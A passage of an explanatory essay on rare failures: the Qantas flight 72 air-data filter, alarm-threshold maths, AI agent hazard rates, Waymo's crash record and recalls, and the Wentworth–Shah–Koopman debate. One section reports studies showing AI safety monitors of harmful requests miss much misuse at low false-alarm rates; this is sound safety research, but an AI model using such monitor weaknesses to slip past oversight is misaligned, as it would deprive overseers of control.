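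Airbus redesigned the filter for the A340 and A330. The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second and normally used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected all air data from that sensor's unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, after the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the median.

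Airbus limited each hold to 1.2 seconds because it considered that the longest an aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The computers then accepted the next readings so that they had a fresh value before they could start another hold. The filter could handle a sudden lasting error, a steady drift, a single spike and most series of spikes.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau and Airbus reconstructed what happened from flight recordings and simulations.

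1. One of the three units that supplied air data began sending brief false values, probably because it was attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. It did not mark these values as invalid.
2. About two minutes later, a spike in the angle of attack from sensor 1 triggered the filter. The computers held the last valid value, 2.3 degrees. The spike ended within a second, too soon for them to reject the unit.
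3. Another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first had started, just as the hold ended. The computers averaged 50.6 degrees from sensor 1 with 2.3 degrees from sensor 2 and got about 26 degrees.
4. At such an angle the wings could stall, which means losing much of their lift. Two automatic protections therefore moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by ten degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.
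5. The aircraft descended 690 feet before the crew recovered. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. The accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The fault in the air-data unit is known to have occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation.

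Airbus's safety assessment had classified the outcome, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, as hazardous. The only cause it included was the simultaneous failure of two air-data units, with a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Airbus had concluded that no fault in a single unit could cause it. The company knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any, and its designers had not anticipated the pattern of errors that produced the pitch-down command.

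One case in 28 million hours is a rate of about $3.6\times10^{-8}$ per hour. The ATSB notes that this is within the range the certification guidance allowed for a hazardous failure, so an accident that injured 119 people was compatible with the official threshold. The rate is about 36 times Airbus's own target, though a single case is weak evidence of the true rate.

Duplication didn't help either. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other, but the separate teams that wrote their software worked from the same specification. The probability limits also didn't cover such a mistake. The ATSB explains that the FAA at the time considered it infeasible to assess how many software errors might remain after testing, so its guidance relied on standards for how developers worked.

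The same air-data unit had already produced spikes for about 30 minutes in September 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. The crew switched it off, a ground test found no fault, and nobody investigated further. ATSB considers the decision not to investigate reasonable because minor equipment faults are common on modern aircraft. But the decision also acted as a threshold that left this fault out. The fault looked harmless because the filter had worked, so the engineers who might have found the weakness never studied it.

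Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for readings that fluctuate repeatedly.

### What applies to learned systems

Engineers wrote the rules that the A330's flight computers followed, and the software worked as specified. None of its behaviour came from training data, so the accident is no evidence about how often learned systems fail.

Learned systems often receive their data through filters like the A330's, and their designers have the same difficulty predicting what faults will look like. The A330's filter was designed on the assumption that spikes would be isolated. An AI system that discards camera frames or sensor readings also relies on assumptions about how errors arise. The ATSB recommends testing different input values in every mode of operation, especially during changes between modes. That advice is just as useful for the switch between a learned controller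 and a backup.

Training a model only on filtered data can make a filter failure more dangerous, because the model never encounters the readings that the filter removes. If one gets through, the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. The fault would also be harder to correct than it was for Airbus. Engineers could replay the inputs that caused the failure, but they would have no single written rule to change, and retraining the model on those inputs might not correct its response to slightly different ones.

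### Where to set an alarm

A monitor gives each case a score, such as the amount of smoke in a room or a model's estimate of how likely a request is to be dangerous. It raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold and otherwise ignores the case, so people don't have to investigate every one.

The best threshold depends on how probable the event is and what mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability of the event, $C_M$ the cost of missing it and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Let $f_1(x)$ be the frequency of score $x$ when the event is happening and $f_0(x)$ its frequency when it isn't. The probability of the event, given the score, is then

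$$q(x)=\frac{p\,f_1(x)}{p\,f_1(x)+(1-p)\,f_0(x)}.$$

Staying silent has an expected cost of $q\,C_M$, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_F$. (For simplicity, a correct alarm costs nothing and prevents all the damage.) An alarm is worth raising when $q\,C_M$ is larger than $(1-q)\,C_F$, which is the same as

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}>\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The left side is the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more common the score is during the event than at other times. The evidence must be stronger for rarer events and can be weaker for more harmful ones.

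In the running example, the event has a probability of one in ten million per decision. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, the same as the guard. If a miss has a loss of one million, the right side is 10, so the system should raise an alarm only for scores at least ten times as common during the event as in normal decisions. If a miss has a loss of a hundred million, the right side is 0.1, so the system should raise an alarm even for some scores that are more common in normal decisions.

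Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for normal decisions and on 4 for the event. The table compares four thresholds for a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day. The last two columns show the average cost per decision from false alarms and misses combined.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Events missed | Cost if a miss costs 1 million | Cost if a miss costs 100 million |
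|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.7% | 7,700 | 0.5% | 0.078 | 0.13 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 7.7% | 0.013 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18% | 0.019 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 39% | 0.039 | 3.9 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is best if a miss causes a loss of one million, and 7.7% is best if the loss is a hundred million. In the more serious case, a rate as low as 0.1% leads to an average loss of 1.8 per decision, compared with only 1 for guarding on every decision without any monitor.

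Underestimating the harm also raises costs. Designers who think a miss costs one million when it costs a hundred million will choose the 0.5% threshold and incur about six times the necessary cost. Underestimating the probability by a factor of 100 would lead to almost exactly the same threshold, because only the product of $p$ and $C_M$ matters when $p$ is small.

### Why operators raise the threshold

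A false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 100 false alarms a day. The real event occurs about once every 100 days, or once for about every 10,000 false alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 100 alarms take more than eight hours, a full day's work for one person. The threshold that is best for the most serious event gives 7,700 alarms a day, which would take about 80 people to check.

Operators therefore have good reason to raise the threshold. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% in the example would save about 33,000 checks a year, and staff would notice the difference on the first day. It would also raise the share of missed events from 18% to 39%, which, with three or four events a year, means about three extra misses every four years. The change could seem like a success for months, although it would cost more than it saved even if each miss cost only one million.

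A monitor with too high a threshold is what reliability engineers call a hidden failure. MIRI's essay compares this to a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not notice until they need it. On a quiet day, the monitor raises no alarms whether it is working well or would miss the next event.

Too many alarms can also hide the useful one. On Qantas flight 72, the crew received false stall and overspeed warnings and a stream of repeated caution messages. According to the ATSB, the message that would have led them to switch off the faulty air-data unit did not appear in time. A better fault detector would have helped more than raising or lowering the threshold for the existing warnings.

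### AI monitors at low false-alarm rates

Recent tests suggest that many AI monitors perform poorly at the false-alarm rates a busy system needs. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested seven monitors that flag harmful requests to a language model, with thresholds set to give false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, two of the monitors caught none of the harmful requests that the model had answered. The monitors were better at catching requests that the model had refused, where a monitor is least needed.

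The same study shows that false-alarm rates can be unreliable. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from one collection of conversations. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. At those rates, a system making 100,000 decisions a day would raise up to 3,600 false alarms instead of the expected 1,000. Stricter thresholds are even harder to set, because 0.1% of 10,000 messages is only ten, so a few unusual messages can move the threshold considerably.

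Monitors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate for the comparison to be fair. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) did this for a monitor that reads a language model's internal signals, comparing it with the model's own refusals. The result depended on where the monitor took its reading. It caught fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did in 13 models when it read the signals at the end of the user's instruction, but more in 12 when it read them slightly later, at a formatting token.

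Many benchmarks allow far more false alarms than the running example could tolerate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports the share of misuse that monitors catch with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. That may be reasonable where misuse is common or another automatic check follows. In the running example, a 10% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day and about a million for each real event. If no threshold brings a monitor's false-alarm rate down to 10%, the benchmark reports the lowest rate that any threshold achieves. It also sets thresholds using the same harmless examples it uses to measure false alarms, so results in real use could be worse.

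A better monitor can reduce both missed misbehaviour and false alarms, but in practice one often increases as the other falls. Across the language-model monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, and the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54. The balance also depended on the type of misbehaviour. Monitors raised few false alarms about flattery and bias but missed many cases. In another category, false alarms rose sharply, perhaps because the instructions required monitors to provide evidence and the text contained easily quoted phrases.

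The acceptable number of false alarms depends mainly on what happens after an alarm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that inserts a marker of doubt into a language model's reasoning when it detects a possible mistake. If the model then reworks the step, the monitor can be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy. A false alarm does little harm here because the model usually returns to the right answer.

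The formula above gives the same kind of break-even point for alarms, which are worthwhile on average if more than $C_F/(C_F+C_M)$ of them are genuine. If only one alarm in 10,000 is genuine, a miss must do about 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. An automatic precaution that causes little disruption could easily meet this condition, but stopping a factory for a day might not.

### Trimming and clipping in training

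The fourth kind of threshold operates before a system is in use. Trimming deletes extreme examples from the training data, and clipping keeps them but reduces their values to a fixed limit. Developers apply similar limits to losses, rewards and the size of each training step.

There are good reasons to do so. Many extreme values are mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. If 999 thermometers read 20 °C and one faulty thermometer reads 2,000 °C, the average is almost 22 °C. Squared error gives such mistakes even more influence. A common remedy is the Huber loss, which treats small errors $e$ like squared error but grows more slowly beyond a chosen limit $\delta$:

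$$L(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta,\\[2pt]\delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta=1$, an error of 10 has a loss of 9.5 instead of 50.

Trimming does more harm when the extreme values are real and the tail is heavy. Suppose an insurer deletes the largest 0.1% of claims before training a model to predict costs. If claims follow an exponential distribution, this removes only 0.8% of the total cost. If they follow a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ of 2.5, it removes 10%, and with an exponent of 2.1 it removes 53%. In that last case, the model might fit the remaining claims well and still underestimate the insurer's average cost by about half.

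Clipping losses or rewards can also change which action seems best. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing system recorded every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so that one set of training parameters would work for many games. It therefore couldn't distinguish a large gain from a small one. In the guard example, capping losses at any value below ten million would teach the system never to guard, however much damage the event does.

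Limits on the size of training steps can reduce the effect of giving rare events more weight. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each based on a batch of examples, and developers often cap the size of an adjustment so that one bad batch can't ruin the model. If they give a rare case 1,000 times the usual weight, its batch may produce an adjustment hundreds of times larger than normal. The cap shrinks the whole adjustment to the permitted size, so much of the extra weight is lost, although the rare case still largely determines the adjustment's direction.

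Trimming is harder to undo than clipping because it deletes extreme examples. Raising a cap or adjusting the weights later helps only if those examples are still in the data. It is safer to delete only values with a known fault, such as those from a broken thermometer, and to keep other extremes for inspection. This takes more work, and someone must still judge whether an unexplained reading is an error or the first record of a new kind of event.

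## How small risks add up over long operation

A rare case can still happen even if the design leaves it out. It is very unlikely to come up in any one decision, but a system that runs for years, or in thousands of copies, makes so many decisions that the case will probably come up eventually.

### From one decision to many

If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent decisions, the chance that none of them involves it is $(1-p)^n$, just as for the examples in a training sample. The chance of at least one event is therefore

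$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

In the running example, $p$ is one in ten million and the system makes 36.5 million decisions a year. It therefore averages $np = 3.65$ events a year, or one every 100 days. The chance of at least one event is about 1% over a single day, 63% over 100 days, and 97% over a year.

While $np$ is small, the chance is almost equal to $np$, so a one-day trial has about a hundredth of the risk of 100 days in service. A system can easily pass such a trial and still be almost certain to meet the event within a year or two. To have less than a 1% chance of meeting it in ten years, the system would need a probability per decision below about one in 36 billion.

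A system can encounter a rare event without failing. If it encounters an average of 3.65 such events a year and handles nine in ten correctly, it fails an average of 0.365 times a year. Its chance of failing at least once is then 31% over one year and 97% over ten years. Cutting the share of events it mishandles to a tenth reduces failures as much as making the events ten times rarer.

### A thousand copies

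A thousand copies of a system accumulate a thousand years of operation in one year. If an event strikes each copy once a century on average, it strikes the fleet about ten times a year. Someone who owns one copy has a 1% chance of seeing the event in a given year and may sensibly decide not to plan for it. The company that runs all 1,000 has only about a one in 22,000 chance of going a year without the event, assuming it strikes each copy independently.

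Even if the copies don't fail independently, the average is still ten failures a year, but the failures are distributed very differently. The table compares three fleets of 1,000 copies with this average.

| Cause of failure | Chance of a year with no failures | A bad year |
|---|---:|---|
| Each copy meets its own event once a century | 0.005% | About 20 failures |
| A flaw that has a 10% chance of being in the shared software makes each copy fail once a decade | 90% | About 100 failures, spread over the year |
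| An outside event disables every copy once a century | 99% | 1,000 failures at once |

All three fleets have the same expected loss if the harm from each failure simply adds up, but each failure often does more harm when many happen at once. A single stalled car is a nuisance, but 1,000 cars stalled at the same time can block ambulances across a city. Most loss functions score each copy separately, so they leave out this extra harm.

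The shared flaw is easier to detect than the outside event, which isn't preceded by smaller failures that could warn the company. The flaw causes a failure every three or four days on average, so the company will probably discover it within weeks and can correct every copy with one software update.

Even a weak connection between copies matters in a large fleet. If each of $m$ copies has probability $q$ of failing in a year, and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of the number of failures is

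$$mq(1-q)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3. A correlation of only 0.01 between failures raises it to about 10.

Shared flaws also weaken backups. If two systems each fail to respond to one emergency in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in a million. If 1% of each system's failures come from a flaw they share, both will fail in about 11 emergencies in a million. Two copies of the same model that receive the same input may share nearly all their failures, so the second copy may add almost no protection. The A330's flight computers had a milder version of this problem, because the two channels in each computer followed the same faulty specification.

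A single flaw can affect an entire fleet of driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, issued two recalls on the same day in November 2026, and each appears to cover all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A software update had fixed one of the two problems before the company filed the recall.

An outside event can also overload the people who support a fleet. Driverless taxi companies employ remote staff to help when a car's software cannot confidently choose what to do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman urges companies to plan for many cars needing help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people on such a day.

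### When the risk changes over time

The accumulation formula assumes that the event is equally likely in every decision. If the probability changes, the sum of the separate probabilities replaces $np$. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and the chance doubles every year as its surroundings become less like its training data. It then has a 28% chance of failing at least once in five years, compared with 5% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%.

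For a system that operates continuously, engineers use the hazard rate $h(t)$, which is the chance of failing in the next short interval, per unit of time, given no failure so far. The chance of reaching time $t$ without a failure is

$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

If the hazard rate $\lambda$ is constant, the probability that the system runs for time $t$ without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Under this assumption, having already run for a year does not change the system's chance of failing tomorrow.

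A machine's hazard rate often follows a bathtub-shaped curve. It is high at first, while faulty parts fail, then low and steady, then high again as parts wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, applies the same curve to AI. It attributes early failures to flawed designs or training data, and later ones to changes in the world since the system was trained. The essay includes no failure data to support this shape, and the curve may be less regular for AI than for machines because a major software update can introduce new faults at any time.

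The curve is a good reason to be careful with the "mean time between failures" that manufacturers quote. A figure of 100 years may come from watching many new copies for a few months each, which provides no data on how often copies fail in their tenth year. Even if the hazard stays constant, 63% of copies will fail before the mean.

### Whether AI agents fail less as a task goes on

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps to carry out a task, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. If its hazard rate rises during a task, splitting a long job into shorter ones with a check between them should help. If the rate falls, the first part of the job needs the most supervision. Researchers have disagreed about whether the rate rises or falls.

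Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length is called the agent's 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. It would complete 99% of tasks that take about 52 seconds, one-seventieth of an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's data at the time, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of 15 minutes. A constant hazard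 rate predicts 80% success at 19 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data were.

Ord suggested that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them usually ruins the whole task because agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would give about 6% at that length.

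Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the timescale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model (0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

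The two curves differ widely for tasks far from the 50% horizon. The table shows the success rates they imply for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Falling hazard ($k=0.6$) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 minutes | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |

An agent with the falling hazard does better on very long tasks but fails six times as often on six-minute ones. Someone who gives an agent thousands of short tasks a day would care much more about the six-minute failure rate in the top row than about the horizon.

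The data are not enough to determine what happens in that row. METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fitted about as well as the Weibull in Hamilton's tests, with each fitting better for seven models. Yet Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with the Weibull than with the log-logistic. The curves agree where agents succeed about half the time, which is where the data are most informative.

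### Why one success curve is not enough

Even a perfectly measured success curve can't show that the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 1% per hour on easy tasks and 50% per hour on hard ones, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. The hazard calculated from the combined success curve falls from about 25% per hour at the start to 1.4% at ten hours, because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works, although its hazard never changes during any task.

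Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Ruiqi Zhao proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If tasks may differ in difficulty, a Weibull success curve with shape 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more within each task, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53.

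Repeated runs provide the missing information. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty $Z$, and an agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. Two independent runs of that task both succeed with the square of this probability, $e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}$. That is the same as the chance of one success on an equally difficult task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

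$$S_2(t)=S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $S_2(t)$ is the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed.

In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes about 46% of ten-hour tasks in a single run and succeeds in both of two runs on 41% of them. It also completes 41% of 20-hour tasks in a single run. The two 41% rates match at twice the original task length, which correctly gives $k=1$. A match at 14 hours would have given $k=2$, meaning a rising hazard, and a match at 40 hours would have given $k=0.5$, meaning a falling hazard.

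Zhao applied this method to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five most capable models suggested that the hazard was not falling, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way gave the same result, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

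These results assume that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that a ten-hour task resembles the first ten hours of a longer one. Neither assumption can be checked with the data. If the second is false, a rising hazard may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths, which would test the second assumption directly. For now, a falling hazard is a weak reason to trust an agent more after several hours without mistakes.

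### Reliability and accuracy

Repeated runs also matter to anyone who uses an agent for the same job every day. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its failures are random, it has only a 21% chance of getting through 30 days without a failure. If an agent with the same average accuracy always fails on the same 5% of jobs, people can learn which ones and do those themselves.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate over several runs of one task, its consistency on that task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others therefore averages 1, while one that succeeds in half its runs of every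 task averages 0.

This is one of 12 measures, which the paper groups into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

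Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to how a user worded a request. Newer models estimated their own chances of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying their wrong answers.

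Newer models also committed fewer rule violations, such as issuing incorrect refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This is sensible, but 26 tasks are far too few to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000. They also used only one software setup for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety. Their results are good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different speeds, but much weaker evidence about rare, severe failures.

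### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

Driverless cars have a much longer public record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected at the human rate.

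An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a similar result for injury crashes. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer of them than human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample there was small.

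In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out some limits of that study. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and lower speeds usually mean less severe crashes. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted. These limits cast doubt on the exact percentage, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference this large.

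The reduction in injury crashes has been steady. It was also 82% after 170 million miles (Waymo, 2026) and after 220 million (Waymo's June 2026 update). Since these are running totals, the most recent 100 million miles must have been about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the earlier ones. The cars drove those miles in about six months, during which expansion did not visibly make them less safe and fixes did not visibly reduce the crash rate further. One possible reason the fixes had no visible effect is that the figures include every crash, whoever caused it. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and better software can do little to stop another driver from hitting a stationary taxi from behind.

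### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

The human rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, so the comparison is weak evidence about how safe the cars are there. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it suspended them in several cities because its cars had trouble with construction zones. A day earlier, the company had stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods (SFist, 2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the construction-zone problem led to a recall of 4,000 cars after 13 incidents.

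Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city.

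The recall documents that Rivers describes list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The incidents are still a serious warning, because workers on foot are often in closed lanes and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, as three did on Route 101.

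The cars' low average crash rate can hide this weakness if construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles. Every driver knows about roadworks, floods and police officers directing traffic, so anticipating these rare events better would not alone have been enough to fix the weakness.

### Fixing failures one at a time

Companies usually respond to a failure by finding its cause and correcting it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this can't work when rare, extreme events cause most of the harm.

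Wentworth imagines a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. Its claims follow a power law with such a heavy tail that the average claim is infinite. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Within a few years it has almost eliminated the $5 million fires that used to happen about once a year, and within a few decades the $25 million fires that happened about once a decade. It has prevented 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite because the largest fires were always the main problem.

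Wentworth's round figures describe a milder tail than one with an infinite average. A $5 million fire every year costs $5 million a year, and a $25 million fire every decade costs $2.5 million a year. If the pattern continues, a $125 million fire every century costs $1.25 million a year. Each kind of fire costs half as much per year as the one before, so the total is $10 million a year, and preventing the first two kinds removes three quarters of it. For the average to be infinite, a fire that is ten times rarer must be at least ten times as large. Each kind would then cost at least as much per year as the one before, and the insurer would make no real progress by preventing the smallest fires first.

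Wentworth accepts that real losses have an upper limit. He thinks the usual problem is a huge number of unrelated rare cases, each doing limited harm. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, he counts a trillion possible problems. Counting each set of six different subsystems once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix individually. But a large number of possible failures doesn't necessarily make failure likely, since most of the combinations may never cause trouble.

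What matters is how often each kind of problem occurs. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. Suppose surprise number $i$ occurs at a rate of $r_i$ per mile, and engineers permanently fix each one the first time it happens. After $T$ miles, the average rate of surprises that remains is

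$$\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_iT}.$$

Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The table shows what a billion miles of testing would achieve for each.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles between occurrences of each kind | Kinds seen in testing | Miles per surprise after fixes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100 million | nearly all | about 22 billion |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

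The two cars would have seemed equally safe at the start, but testing makes one about 22,000 times safer and the other 1% safer. Halving the second car's rate would take about 69 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at that pace it would take more than 300 years. A fleet 100 times as large would need three or four years.

Real roads are probably somewhere in between, with some common surprises and many rare ones. If the frequencies of these surprises follow a power law, the remaining risk shrinks with experience, fairly quickly if the power law is steep and very slowly if it is flatter. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for driving.

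The formula assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic. Late in 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations that US regulators are now investigating happened after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Koopman speculates that retraining is difficult when one neural network learns the whole task from camera images to steering, because engineers can't tell which new examples will change a particular behaviour. New kinds of surprise also appear as roads and vehicles change, so the total may never reach zero.

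In another way, the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. A car that learns what traffic cones mean may handle thousands of layouts it has never seen. The risk then depends on how well the system generalises, and counting possible situations doesn't measure that.

### How low a failure rate has to be

Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that a product can sometimes fail and still be useful, as long as its failure rate is below some threshold, and that testing and fixing may be enough to get it there. Large technology companies build very complex software this way. The threshold can still be very low, since few people would use a word processor that failed to save one document in 1,000.

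Wentworth answered that commercial software is full of bugs, which people tolerate because they rarely kill anyone. When engineers need high reliability, he argued, they write formal specifications and design tests to break the system, rather than starting with a faulty program and waiting for problems. Koopman, much like Shah, now asks whether companies can catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. For driverless taxis, he thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

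Waymo's record supports Shah on ordinary city driving, where its cars already have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it supports Wentworth and Koopman on rare situations. Floods, closed lanes, school buses and hand signals have little in common, so fixing how the cars handle one does little to help with the others, and at least two of the fixes failed. Confirming that a new fix works can also take many more miles than finding the fault did.

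Waymo has so far responded to its cars entering closed lanes by keeping them off freeways. This avoids the fault without fixing it, so it works immediately, even if nobody yet understands why the cars enter closed lanes. It also prevents every other surprise the cars could meet on a freeway. Only a system that can refuse some of its work can use this strategy, and a taxi service can do that more easily than a power grid.

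Learning from failures also requires surviving them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares, began using new software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2013 that old code on that server had become active again and sent millions of unintended orders to the market. The firm lost more than $400 million in the roughly 45 minutes it took to stop the orders. The mistake would have been easy to correct, but Knight did not survive as an independent company.

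## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A single failure can be disastrous for a trading system like Knight Capital's, so someone has to estimate the chance of one beforehand. Running the system many times and counting the failures works only if the failure rate is above about one divided by the number of runs. Other methods can estimate lower rates by using additional information about the inputs, the system's internal workings or the shape of the tail of the distribution, but their estimates are only as reliable as that information.

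### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without failing. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-np}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

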